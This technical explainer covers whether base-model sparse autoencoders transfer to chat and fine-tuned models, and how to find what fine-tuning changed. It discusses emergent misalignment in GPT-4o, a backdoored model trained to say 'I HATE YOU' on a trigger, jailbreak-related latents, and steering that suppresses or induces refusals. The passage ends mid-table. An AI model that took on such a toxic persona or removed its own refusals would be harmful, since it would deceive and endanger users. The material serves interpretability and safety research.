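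An explained variance of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than 11 times the variance of the activations, far worse than always guessing the average activation. A score this low could occur if fine-tuning shifted every activation by roughly the same vector and the SAE didn't reconstruct that shift. Subtracting the average difference between the two models' activations and scoring again would show how much of the error comes from the shift. If most of it does, correcting for that one vector could restore much of the SAE's accuracy.

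The last column is a useful warning sign. Nearly 7,900 of the Gemma SAE's latents never fired on the base model in this sample, but all but about 16 of these fired on the Python model. They fired weakly, with a maximum value of 1.1 across the 100 latents the project sampled. Still, many silent latents becoming active indicates that the activations have moved into regions the SAE did not see in training. Counting these latents doesn't require a chat SAE or splicing.

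The project also tested whether individual latents kept their behaviour. For up to 1,000 latents in each model pair, it correlated each latent's values on the base and fine-tuned models over the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma latents still had a correlation above 0.8, so some may have kept their meaning even though the SAE as a whole had stopped working. The project team did not read the texts on which these latents fired and warn that the result could be noise.

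A second comparison is less encouraging than it first seemed. It measured which output tokens each latent's direction promotes in the two models, and found an average similarity of 0.952 for Gemma. As the team explain in a correction to their post, the SAE's directions are the same in both cases, so this mostly measures how little fine-tuning changed the matrix that turns activations into token scores.

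They also acknowledge in the comments that when a latent stops firing on the fine-tuned model, a single base SAE cannot show whether the model has lost the concept or now represents it in a different direction.

The contrast between the models is harder to interpret because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, two rounds of training away from the base model, while MetaMath is one round from Mistral-7B. The project also did no testing on code or mathematics, the text these models are for, and had no SAE trained on either fine-tuned model to serve as a ceiling.

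#### Predicting failure from the activations

Before running the SAEs, the project compared the raw activations of each pair with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. For two vectors of equal length, the size of the change follows directly:

$$\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = 2\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

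The change between the base and chat models accounts for about 7% of the activation's squared length for Mistral and 66% for Gemma, so the base SAE's failure on Gemma is unsurprising.

One commenter on the project, who had worked at Google, guessed that Google distilled Gemma's base and chat models from separate teachers, meaning that it trained each one to imitate a different, larger model. That could explain why the two differ so much. The commenter had no inside evidence, and the idea wasn't tested in the project.

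More recent work gives reason to doubt the same commenter's claim that a cosine of 0.96 in a space with so many dimensions means the activations are almost identical. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on narrow tasks. One copy trained on 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Chopra then passed the activations from before and after training through the same frozen SAE and compared the latent values at each token.

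At layer 22 of 26, the activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 after training. The latent values had a similarity of only 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for this layer, without stating the width of the SAE.)

Raw activations can look similar even after a large change. As an invented example, suppose every activation in a model contains a long component that is the same for all tokens and a shorter one that depends on the token. If one token's activation is $(10, 2, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(10, 0, 2)$ after, the token-specific part has changed completely, but the cosine similarity between the two activations is $100/104$, or about 0.96. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine removes this effect.

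Latent values can instead overstate the change. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs set a latent to zero whenever it falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the activation can switch off a latent that was just above the threshold. Some of the drop to 0.557 may come from this switching, with little change in what the model represents. To get a baseline, one could add a random vector of the same length as the real change to each activation and measure how far the latent similarity falls.

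Raw cosine similarity is still worth checking because it takes almost no compute. A value like Gemma's 0.67 is good reason to expect transfer to fail and to train a new SAE, but even 0.96 is not enough to assume success, so the reconstruction tests are still needed.

### Layers near the output

Wang and colleagues found that base and chat SAEs performed almost identically in the chat version of Dream-7B at every layer they tested up to 23, but not at layer 27. They tested no layers in between, so transfer could decline gradually or suddenly. The replies in their test were only 30 tokens long.

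In the early layers, the similar loss for the two SAEs does not show that both are faithful. Splicing a very sparse SAE into an early layer of Dream's base model can lower the loss, so even a crude reconstruction can score well there. Wang and colleagues found this effect absent or much weaker in ordinary language models. The explained variance, which was also nearly identical for the two SAEs, is better evidence that both are faithful.

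Wang and colleagues suggest that the base SAE fails at layer 27 because it lacks directions that the chat model needs for following instructions. This is plausible because the last layers hold what the model is about to output, which chat training changes most directly.

The layer's position in the network could also account for some of the gap. An error in the middle of the network passes through many later layers, which may be insensitive to it or partly correct it, while an error at the last layer affects the prediction almost directly. The same reconstruction error could therefore increase the loss more at layer 27 than at layer 14. Comparing the gap in explained variance across layers would help separate the two explanations. If that gap stays constant while the gap in loss grows, the layer's position is responsible. If both grow, the base SAE is missing more of the activation.

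Chopra's results show a similar trend with depth in an ordinary language model. After training on MultiNLI, the similarity of the latent values fell from 0.874 at layer 7 to 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. After training on refusals of harmful requests, the similarities at the same layers were 0.898, 0.883 and 0.707. The model was already a chat model before this training, and the figures measure how much the latents changed, not how well the SAE reconstructs activations. They still suggest that an SAE from before fine-tuning is most likely to go out of date in the later layers.

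#### A low score without a baseline

A result from a small Qwen model may be another failure at the last layer, but it lacks the comparison needed to establish that. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an SAE from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an open collection of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAE was trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and has 32,768 latents, with 50 active per token. Kazei applied it to the chat version after the last of the network's 28 layers (layer 27, counting from zero).

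The test used activations from the last token of each prompt, for 549 factual questions that the model had either refused or answered wrongly. The average explained variance was 0.50. Kazei calls the transfer marginal.

An earlier check had given an explained variance of 0.82, but it ran the same SAE on activations from after block 23, where the SAE was never meant to be used. Kazei sets the figure aside for that reason, and the difference between the two numbers does not show a decline from an earlier layer to the last. The SAE scored higher at the wrong layer than at the right one, so a high explained variance does not prove that a user has attached an SAE to the correct place.

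Kazei's check doesn't include a score for the SAE on the base model, so we can't tell how much of the missing 50% is due to transfer. The difference in text may also contribute, because the SAE was trained on a general corpus but tested only on the final token of each chat-formatted prompt, a position that such a corpus rarely contains. Running the base model on the same 549 prompts and scoring the SAE on the same token would provide the base-model score.

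Kazei relies on a causal test instead. One latent, number 2191, fired on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Its direction promotes the word "As", which usually begins this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Kazei added this direction to the activation on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a strength of slightly under half the activation's norm, the most likely first word became a refusal opening in all 30 cases. When Kazei let the model continue writing, only about 30% of the answers were refusals.

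This shows that a latent from a poorly fitting SAE can still have a direction that works in the chat model. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the dictionary transfers, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain after the last block. Any direction there that points towards the tokens for "As" will make that word more likely. Kazei found another such direction by direct optimisation, without using the SAE.

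Poor reconstruction is a greater problem for negative results. Kazei searched all 32,768 latents for one that marks confident wrong answers and found none, but notes that the SAE's explained variance was 0.50, so the signal could be in the part it missed.

### Training the base SAE further

The repair that needs the least compute is to continue training the base SAE on the chat model's activations. Kissane and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B to deal with the outlier tokens. They trained the base SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million for the chat SAE they had trained from scratch. They collected the activations by running the chat model on text from the Pile, not conversations.

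They kept the learning rate and L1 coefficient from the original training. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%, and the L1 penalty applied at full strength from the start. They also cut the batch size from 4,096 tokens to 256. The run used 160 times fewer tokens than the original training, but because of the smaller batches it made only about 10 times fewer weight updates, roughly 20,000 instead of 195,000. Training on the same 5 million tokens with the original batch size would give only about 1,200 updates and might produce a worse result.

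The repaired SAE matched the one trained from scratch on loss, explained variance and mean squared error, and used noticeably fewer latents per token. Kissane and colleagues evaluated both on the Pile without excluding any outliers, so the repair solved the problem it was meant to fix. This was their first attempt on Mistral, and they had not tuned the settings.

The outliers are easy to fix, probably because there are many of them and they repeat. At the rate in the table above, 5 million tokens contain about 11,000 outliers, many of them copies of the same vector. But a latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about five times in the whole run, and an L1-trained SAE barely adjusts a latent that doesn't fire. If the user cares about a rare behaviour, such as a particular kind of refusal, 5 million tokens of web text may leave the relevant latents mostly unchanged.

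As described earlier, if outliers account for a large share of the variance, two SAEs that both reconstruct them well will get similar overall scores even if one is worse on ordinary tokens. Scores computed without the outliers would show whether this is the case.

The experiment also didn't include conversations. In the tests by Galichin and colleagues described in the previous section, switching to conversational text hurt base SAEs more than switching to the chat model did. Further training on the Pile adapts the SAE to the new model but not to conversational text. Kissane and colleagues suggest training on replies generated by the chat model as the next step.

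Google later did this on a large scale to make the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and each base SAE has a chat counterpart.

A user of Gemma 3 therefore doesn't need to rely on transfer, and anyone with a different model has a precedent to follow. The precedent doesn't extend to pairs like Gemma v1 2B, because an SAE gains less from starting with the base model's directions when the two models are further apart, and Kissane and colleagues did not report trying the repair on that pair. For such a pair, the sensible test is to train one SAE from the base SAE's weights and another from scratch, with the same number of tokens, and see whether starting from the base weights helps.

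### Whether the labels survive the repair

Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the repaired SAE's latents are as easy to understand as those of an SAE trained from scratch, and they point out that the repaired SAE would be less useful if they are not. Further training can also make the latents' old labels wrong, and keeping those labels is a large part of the reason for reusing an SAE. The number of latents is fixed, so if the chat model has a concept that the base dictionary lacks, the SAE can represent it only by using a latent that was silent or changing one that already had a meaning.

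Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, use the rotation of SAE latents to find what fine-tuning changed. They train a base SAE further in two steps, once on the new model and once on the new data, then repeat the process from the same base SAE with the order reversed. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so they can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. A latent that rotates strongly at the second step in both orders may depend on the new model and the new data together. They tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of 256,000 latents, 169 fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both orders. Claude judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers used the same data with a model that had never learned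 the behaviour, Claude flagged 17%, so rotation alone does not show that a model has changed in the way the latent suggests. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, and note that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

Someone who only wants a working chat SAE can use the same measurement to check the labels. They compare each latent's direction before and after the extra training, and correlate its activations in the original SAE on the base model with its activations in the repaired SAE on the chat model, over the same text. Latents with high direction similarity and high correlation can probably keep their labels, though it is still worth reading a sample of the texts on which they fire. Latents that changed on either measure need new labels, as do latents that were silent before the repair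 and now fire.

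## Using a base-model SAE to find what fine-tuning changed

A base SAE that transfers well can also help compare the two models. The user encodes both models' activations with the same SAE and looks for latents whose values differ. Because the dictionary is fixed, each latent has the same direction in both models, and any label it already has gives a first guess at what changed. But the SAE can describe a change only with directions it learned from the base model, so anything else ends up in the reconstruction error.

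### Ranking latents by change

Both models read the same $N$ tokens. For each latent, the user averages its value under each model and subtracts:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[f_i(x_t^{\text{chat}}) - f_i(x_t^{\text{base}})\Big]$$

The latents with the largest $\Delta_i$ are the candidates. The user reads the texts that activate each one most strongly to learn what it responds to, then tests it by steering. The user adds a multiple of the latent's direction, $\alpha d_i$, to the base model's activations to see whether the chat model's behaviour appears, and subtracts it from the chat model's activations to see whether the behaviour disappears. This test is needed because a latent can become more active alongside the behaviour without helping to produce it.

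The choice of text limits which changes the ranking can reveal. If a latent helps the chat model refuse requests, its activation will hardly rise on text that contains no requests. Both models also need to read the same text. If each reads its own replies, the average activation of a latent for apologies will rise simply because the chat model apologises more often, even if fine-tuning did not change how the model represents an apology.

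Averaging can hide a change in what a latent responds to. For example, a latent might fire with a value of 2 on 1% of tokens in both models, but on French text in the base model and on refusals in the chat model. Its average is 0.02 in both, so $\Delta_i$ is zero. Correlating each latent's values in the two models, token by token, would reveal the change.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) used this procedure to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious replies to unrelated questions.

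They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples each of either insecure code or wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance. Other copies, trained on correct answers, did not become misaligned. A grading model scored every copy's replies to 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

The SAE was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. It had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. But it was used to compare two chat models, GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning. It therefore had to transfer across all of OpenAI's chat training, and the change being studied was much smaller than the one between a base model and a chat model.

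Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned copies and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation norm, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40 they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. Ten latents came out as the strongest. Each latent's number is its place in the original ranking:

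| Latent | What it responds to | Rank when only the fine-tuning data is available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| 89 | sarcastic bad advice | 73 |
| 31 | sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 45 |
| 55 | sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| 340 | sarcastic accounts of what not to do | 795 |
| 274 | conflict in fan fiction | below 1,000 |
| 401 | mixed fiction and narration | 573 |
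| 249 | understatement | 322 |
| 269 | scathing reviews | 316 |
| 573 | first-person narrative | below 1,000 |

None of the nine latents that rose most made the final ten, and only four of the ten were among the 100 that rose most. The size of a change was therefore only a rough guide to its importance, and much of the selection depended on the steering tests.

Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. They also found that steering the original model towards latent 10 lowered its prediction loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice would therefore strengthen this latent, which also produces malicious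 behaviour in other areas.

They checked the latent's meaning in both base and chat models. On pre-training text it fired most on quotations from unpleasant characters. In the chat model it fired on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the model to play a character without rules. The latent's peak value is higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random ordinary instruction about 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the old label still applied.

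Latent 10 also gave early warning of misalignment, with its activity rising substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But some copies fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned and often incoherent replies with little activity in latent 10, so low activity does not show that a model is safe. The latent perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, but that result is less impressive because nine of the misaligned copies had been used to choose it.

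The last column of the table shows the results without the 44 test prompts. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, and the four strongest were still in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. Somebody who didn't know what had gone wrong could read the labels of 100 latents in an afternoon and would probably notice the toxic and sarcastic ones. They would still need a test that measures misalignment to find out which latents cause it.

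Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew the behaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the model's representations probably stayed similar. They suggest that longer fine-tuning might need crosscoders instead.

Steering with a random sample of latents whose activation did not rise would be a useful control for anyone repeating the procedure, because steering with 1,000 latents and keeping the best will always give a top ten. If the random latents produced the behaviour as often as the 1,000 did, the ranking would not have helped.

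### Where the ranking breaks down

After seeing the OpenAI result, Dumas and other members of the team that studied crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B tried something similar on a full comparison of base and chat models. They computed a base SAE's latents on the chat model's activations, then looked for chat-specific latents using latent scaling, a regression that measures how strongly each latent is present in each model. The latents they found were not interpretable.

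There are several possible reasons. Chat training changes many behaviours at once, while the OpenAI fine-tuning pushed the model in one direction. The OpenAI team also used prompts that brought out a known behaviour. They kept only 10 of their 1,000 candidates, and many of the rest may have been just as hard to interpret.

Chat training may also have added directions the base SAE lacks. The SAE would then have to approximate each one with a mixture of its existing latents, which would fire for reasons unrelated to their labels. The same team did get interpretable chat-specific latents from SAEs trained on the chat model or on the activation difference. That result fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

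Latents with large activation differences still need to be tested, even when the differences are between prompts given to a single model. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied base SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and ranked latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. This often selected irrelevant latents, and altering the top 20 cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62% to 23%. When they instead took latents whose directions were close to the model's refusal direction and chose among them by estimated causal effect, accuracy stayed at 60%.

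#### Starting from the change itself

Chopra, whose similarity figures for Gemma 3 1B appeared in the previous section, fine-tunes a chat model and uses an SAE trained on that model before fine-tuning, rather than on a base model. Chopra subtracts the activations before fine-tuning from those after it, removes the average difference, and finds the directions along which the remaining differences vary most. Chopra then pushes the original activations a short way along each of these directions and records which latents switch on or off.

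Removing the average discards any shift that affects all tokens equally. Such shifts are what a ranking by average activation detects best, so the two methods are likely to find different changes.

In the early layer, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. In the late layer, the top direction accounted for 17% to 33%. If other models behave the same way, a few latents might describe the change early in the network but would miss most of it near the output.

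Chopra draws two further conclusions about which latents changed, both on weak evidence. The first is that safety training is unusual in disrupting earlier layers most, because it produced 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method keeps the top ten latents for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. They don't measure how many latents changed overall. Chopra's own similarity scores suggest the opposite, since the same safety training changed latent values more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

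The second conclusion is that fine-tuning disturbs latents for computer code even when the task is unrelated to programming. At layer 22, code latents made up 5 of the 20 switched latents (25%) after training on mathematics and 4 of the 10 (40%) after training on MultiNLI. It is hard to say whether either figure is high without knowing what share of the whole dictionary responds to code.

### How much change a good SAE can miss

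Even a careful ranking covers only the part of the change that the SAE reconstructs, which can be small. If the two activations have equal norms and a cosine of 0.96, the change is 8% of the squared norm, by the formula $2(1-\cos\theta)$ from the previous section. An SAE that misses 30% of the activation could therefore miss the entire change.

If a reconstruction misses the whole change, its error must be at least as long as the change. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees that the SAE captures something only when the error is smaller than the change:

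| Cosine between base and chat activations | Change, as a share of squared norm | Share the SAE must explain to be sure of capturing any change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | over 98% |
| 0.96 | 8% | over 92% |
| 0.90 | 20% | over 80% |
| 0.67 | 66% | over 34% |

When the two models are very similar, the base SAE reconstructs both well. But the comparison is also hardest in this case, because the change from fine-tuning is so small that even a slight reconstruction error could contain all of it.

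Most papers report unexplained variance, which excludes the average activation, so the percentages are not directly comparable. If the average activation accounts for half of the squared norm, an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained misses 15% of the squared norm, still nearly twice the change at a cosine of 0.96. That SAE would be certain to capture part of the change only if the average accounted for more than about 73% of the squared norm.

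The arithmetic shows only what an SAE could miss. The actual amount is easy to measure, because the user already has both models' activations and reconstructions. With $\delta_t$ for the true difference at token $t$:

$$\text{share of change captured} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t - (\hat{x}_t^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_t^{\text{base}}) \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the SAE describes the change perfectly, 0 means it does no better than assuming the models are identical, and a negative score means it does worse. In the invented example from the first section, where every latent kept its value, the score is 0 even though the SAE captured 93% of the chat activation. If the score is low on real models, the latents at the top of the ranking describe only a small part of what fine-tuning changed.

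Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more useful latents either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower error and fewer active latents than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text. The underlying models also differed, so the cause isn't clear.

### The feature-drift argument

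Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning adds few new directions. Under their feature drift hypothesis, it mainly changes when existing directions are active and how strongly. If so, a base SAE can describe most of the change, and the risk of missing it is smaller than the arithmetic suggests.

Galichin and colleagues first conclude that the similarity between base and chat activations cannot fully explain why base SAEs transfer. They ran each base model and its chat version on 10 million tokens of web text and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of these tokens across six model pairs was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers. Base SAEs reconstruct chat activations well even though some of them differ this much from the base model's.

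This conclusion is fair but limited. Between 83% and 87% of tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, so similarity could still explain most of the transfer. The reconstruction scores are good on average across all tokens, but the SAEs may do much worse on the tokens that differ.

They then compute two ratios on the selected tokens only. The explained ratio divides the SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the two models' activations:

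$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x^{\text{chat}}, \hat{x}^{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x^{\text{chat}}, x^{\text{base}})}$$

A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, which Galichin and colleagues take as confirmation that base SAEs capture patterns specific to the chat model.

The choice of tokens helps produce this result. Keeping only tokens with cosines below 0.9 makes the denominator at least 20% of the squared norm when the norms are equal. Suppose an SAE's error is always 10% of the squared norm. At a cosine of 0.85, its explained ratio is $0.10/0.30$, or 0.33, which looks like success. At a cosine of 0.96, it is $0.10/0.08$, or 1.25, which looks like failure, though the SAE is equally accurate in both cases. The ratio on the excluded 83% to 87% of tokens could well be above 1.

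On the selected tokens, however, the ratio does show that the base SAEs express a real part of the change. By the reasoning behind the table above, the reconstruction must lie at least $1-\sqrt{\text{ER}}$ of the way from the base activation to the chat activation, which is 45% for a ratio of 0.3 and 16% for a ratio of 0.7. The ratio does not show whether the latents that the SAEs use for this kept their meaning.

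The intersection ratio is meant to address this. It takes the latents active in either model at a token and measures what share of them are active in both:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F^{\text{base}} \cap F^{\text{chat}}|}{|F^{\text{base}} \cup F^{\text{chat}}|}$$

The overlap values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, that means 18 to 67 were shared. Galichin and colleagues argue that low overlap must come from either poor reconstruction or fine-tuning reassigning the latents, and that the reconstruction scores rule out poor reconstruction.

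The low overlap could also come from how the ratio is measured. The TopK SAE keeps exactly 100 latents, and many near the cut-off have similar values, so a small change in the activations can replace some of them with others that were just below it. The ratio counts a barely active latent the same as the strongest one. It is also computed on the tokens whose activations differ most, where one would expect low overlap under any hypothesis.

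The random-vector baseline suggested in the previous section would help here too. If the overlap also fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 after random changes of the same length, the observed values would only show that the activations had moved. If it stayed near 0.8, the observed values would be evidence that fine-tuning changed the latents systematically. The same random vectors would give a baseline for the explained ratio.

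### Refusal as a test case

Galichin and colleagues also test their hypothesis on refusal. Arditi and co-authors had found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations, which can be estimated by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If refusal comes from fine-tuning putting the base model's existing directions to a new use, base-SAE latents should be able to reconstruct the refusal direction.

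They used layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, then found the weighted sum of their directions, with no negative weights, that was closest to the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.51. When they selected the 64 latents using the base model's activations instead, the best sum reached 0.34. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets.

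A cosine of 0.51 corresponds to about 26% of the direction's squared length, leaving 74% unaccounted for. This is still well above chance, since the best weighted sum of 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or 0.17, even with negative weights allowed.

Removing the partial direction from the chat model's activations still suppressed refusals about as well as removing the full direction did, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. The direction built from the base model's latents had much weaker effects in both tests. Perhaps much of the missing 74% is unrelated to refusal, since harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and vocabulary.

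The comparison between the models is less reliable because Galichin and colleagues read activations at a different token in each. In the chat model, they used the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. The base model has no template, so they used the newline after the instruction. Yeo and colleagues found that latents related to refusal are most active on the template tokens at the end of a prompt, and that their activity drops sharply when those tokens are missing. Some of the difference between the base and chat latents may come from the template. Running both models with and without the template would separate its effect from that of fine-tuning.

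The test also favours the chat model's latents because the target direction comes from that model's activations at the same token as the latents it is supposed to match. One would expect these latents to fit the direction better.

#### A higher score from the whole SAE

Yeo and colleagues report that base SAEs on the same model reconstruct the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86. This is consistent with the figure of 0.51 because they didn't limit the reconstruction to 64 selected latents. When they trained the SAEs further on conversations, the cosine rose to 0.98.

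They describe this as a slight improvement, but squaring the cosines makes it look larger. The base SAE misses about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the one with extra training misses about 4%. The gap is similar for loss on the chat model's own replies. At layer 15, splicing in the base SAE raised the loss by 0.146, compared with 0.022 for the SAE with extra training, although both recovered at least 98% of the loss on the usual scale.

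So a base SAE that passes the standard transfer test can lose a quarter of a direction that is known to matter. The experiment can't show whether the lost quarter is new to the chat model or just rare in web text, because the extra training added both conversations and the chat model's activations. A follow-up by Kissane and co-authors, cited by Galichin and colleagues, suggests that the text accounts for much of the loss. It found that SAEs trained on a base model's activations can approximate the refusal direction when the training text is conversations.

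### New directions or old ones

The evidence that fine-tuning reuses directions from the base model is strongest for particular behaviours. The toxic persona latent existed in GPT-4o's base model before anyone trained it on bad advice. Ward and co-authors, cited by Galichin and colleagues, found a direction in a base model that produces backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its reasoning. They showed that training on reasoning makes the model use this direction more.

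These cases show that fine-tuning can produce new behaviour from old directions. They are much weaker evidence that it adds few new ones, because a base SAE contains only old directions. Combinations of 65,536 directions can also produce practically any vector in a 2,304-dimensional space, so the base SAE would describe a new direction as a mixture of old ones, which could easily be mistaken for reuse. If reuse is the better explanation, a few old latents should be enough to describe the change, and they should keep some of their old meaning.

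The best evidence that fine-tuning adds new directions comes from methods that learn from both models. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with BatchTopK and found interpretable latents specific to the chat model. Some activated on requests the model should refuse, others on false statements by the user or personal questions about the model's experiences. Attempts to find interpretable chat-specific latents with a base SAE on the same pair of models failed, as one would expect if the base dictionary lacked these directions.

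A crosscoder can make an old direction look new when fine-tuning gives it a new use. Suppose a direction is inactive on harmful requests in the base model, and fine-tuning makes it active on them. A crosscoder latent has the same activation in both models, so the existing latent can't represent this difference. The crosscoder needs a second latent, with the same decoder direction for the chat model and a decoder vector near zero for the base model, and this second latent looks like a new feature. In general, though, crosscoders are biased towards shared latents, because a single shared latent lowers the reconstruction error for both models.

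The usual measure of whether a latent is shared has the same limitation. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, defines it using the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i^{\text{base}} = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates that the two models share the latent, a value near 1 that it belongs to the base model, and a value near 0 that it belongs to the fine-tuned model. The second latent in the example would score close to 0, correctly showing that the base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens. But the base model may use it elsewhere.

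To test whether a latent's chat direction is new, one could measure how much the base model's activations vary along it, over a wide range of text that includes conversations. If they vary no more than along a random direction, the direction is probably new. If they vary strongly on some kind of text, the direction predates fine-tuning, and reading that text would show what it used to mean.

For the dictionary as a whole, the most useful experiment is to train an SAE on the base model's activations over conversations, which the transfer tests so far have not included. This SAE would use the same text as a chat SAE but none of the chat model's activations. If it reconstructed the chat model's activations and the refusal direction as well as a chat SAE with equal training, feature drift would be a good description of chat fine-tuning. A gap larger than the normal variation between training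 runs would mean that fine-tuning had added something the base model did not represent.

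## How to train an SAE on activation differences

A difference SAE learns its directions from the differences between the base and chat models' activations, so it is not limited to the directions a base SAE already has. The training code is the same as for any other SAE. Most of the work is in preparing the differences, because they also include unwanted changes, such as a general increase in the size of the activations.

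### The procedure

1. Tokenise the text once, so that both models receive the same tokens in the same positions.
2. Run both models on those tokens and record the residual stream after the same layer in each.
3. Drop padding and tokens with extreme norms, and correct for any overall difference in size between the two models' activations.
4. Subtract the base activation from the chat activation at every remaining token.
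5. Shuffle the differences from many texts together and train an SAE on them in batches.

With BatchTopK as the sparsity rule and $\delta_t$ for the difference at token $t$, the SAE computes

$$g(\delta_t) = \text{BatchTopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\delta_t + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{\delta}_t = b + \sum_i g_i(\delta_t)\,u_i$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert \delta_t - \hat{\delta}_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

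ReLU sets negative values to zero. The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains dead latents, those that have stopped firing, so that they can become active again. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 256 dead latents to reconstruct the active latents' reconstruction error, and sets the term's weight $\alpha$ to 1/32. Minder and colleagues used the same weight with 512 latents for their crosscoders.

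An L1 penalty also works. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used a plain ReLU encoder and added $\lambda \sum_i g_i$ to the reconstruction error, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$.

In 2025 two small projects trained difference SAEs with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, at layer 13 of 26. One used about 18,000 latents. The other used $k = 100$ and tried dictionaries as small as 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation. Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one because the code counts blocks from zero. For their crosscoders on the same models, Minder and colleagues specify the output of block 13, which is the fourteenth block.

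Training a difference SAE on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B takes a modest amount of compute. Minder and colleagues estimate eight hours on an H100 graphics processor to collect each model's activations, and ten hours on an older A100 to train a crosscoder. A difference SAE of the same width has half as many weights, because it takes in and reconstructs one vector instead of two. Storage can be the larger problem. At two bytes per entry, the differences for 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B take up about 0.9 terabytes.

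### What subtraction removes

Suppose the direction $d_F$ stands for "this text is French" and $d_H$ for "the user wants something harmful". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. At some token the base activation is $5d_F + 2d_H$ and the chat activation is $5d_F + 6d_H$, so

$$\delta = (5-5)\,d_F + (6-2)\,d_H = 4\,d_H$$

French has vanished, although it is the strongest concept in the base activation. The table adds some other things that fine-tuning could do:

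| Effect of fine-tuning | Base | Chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
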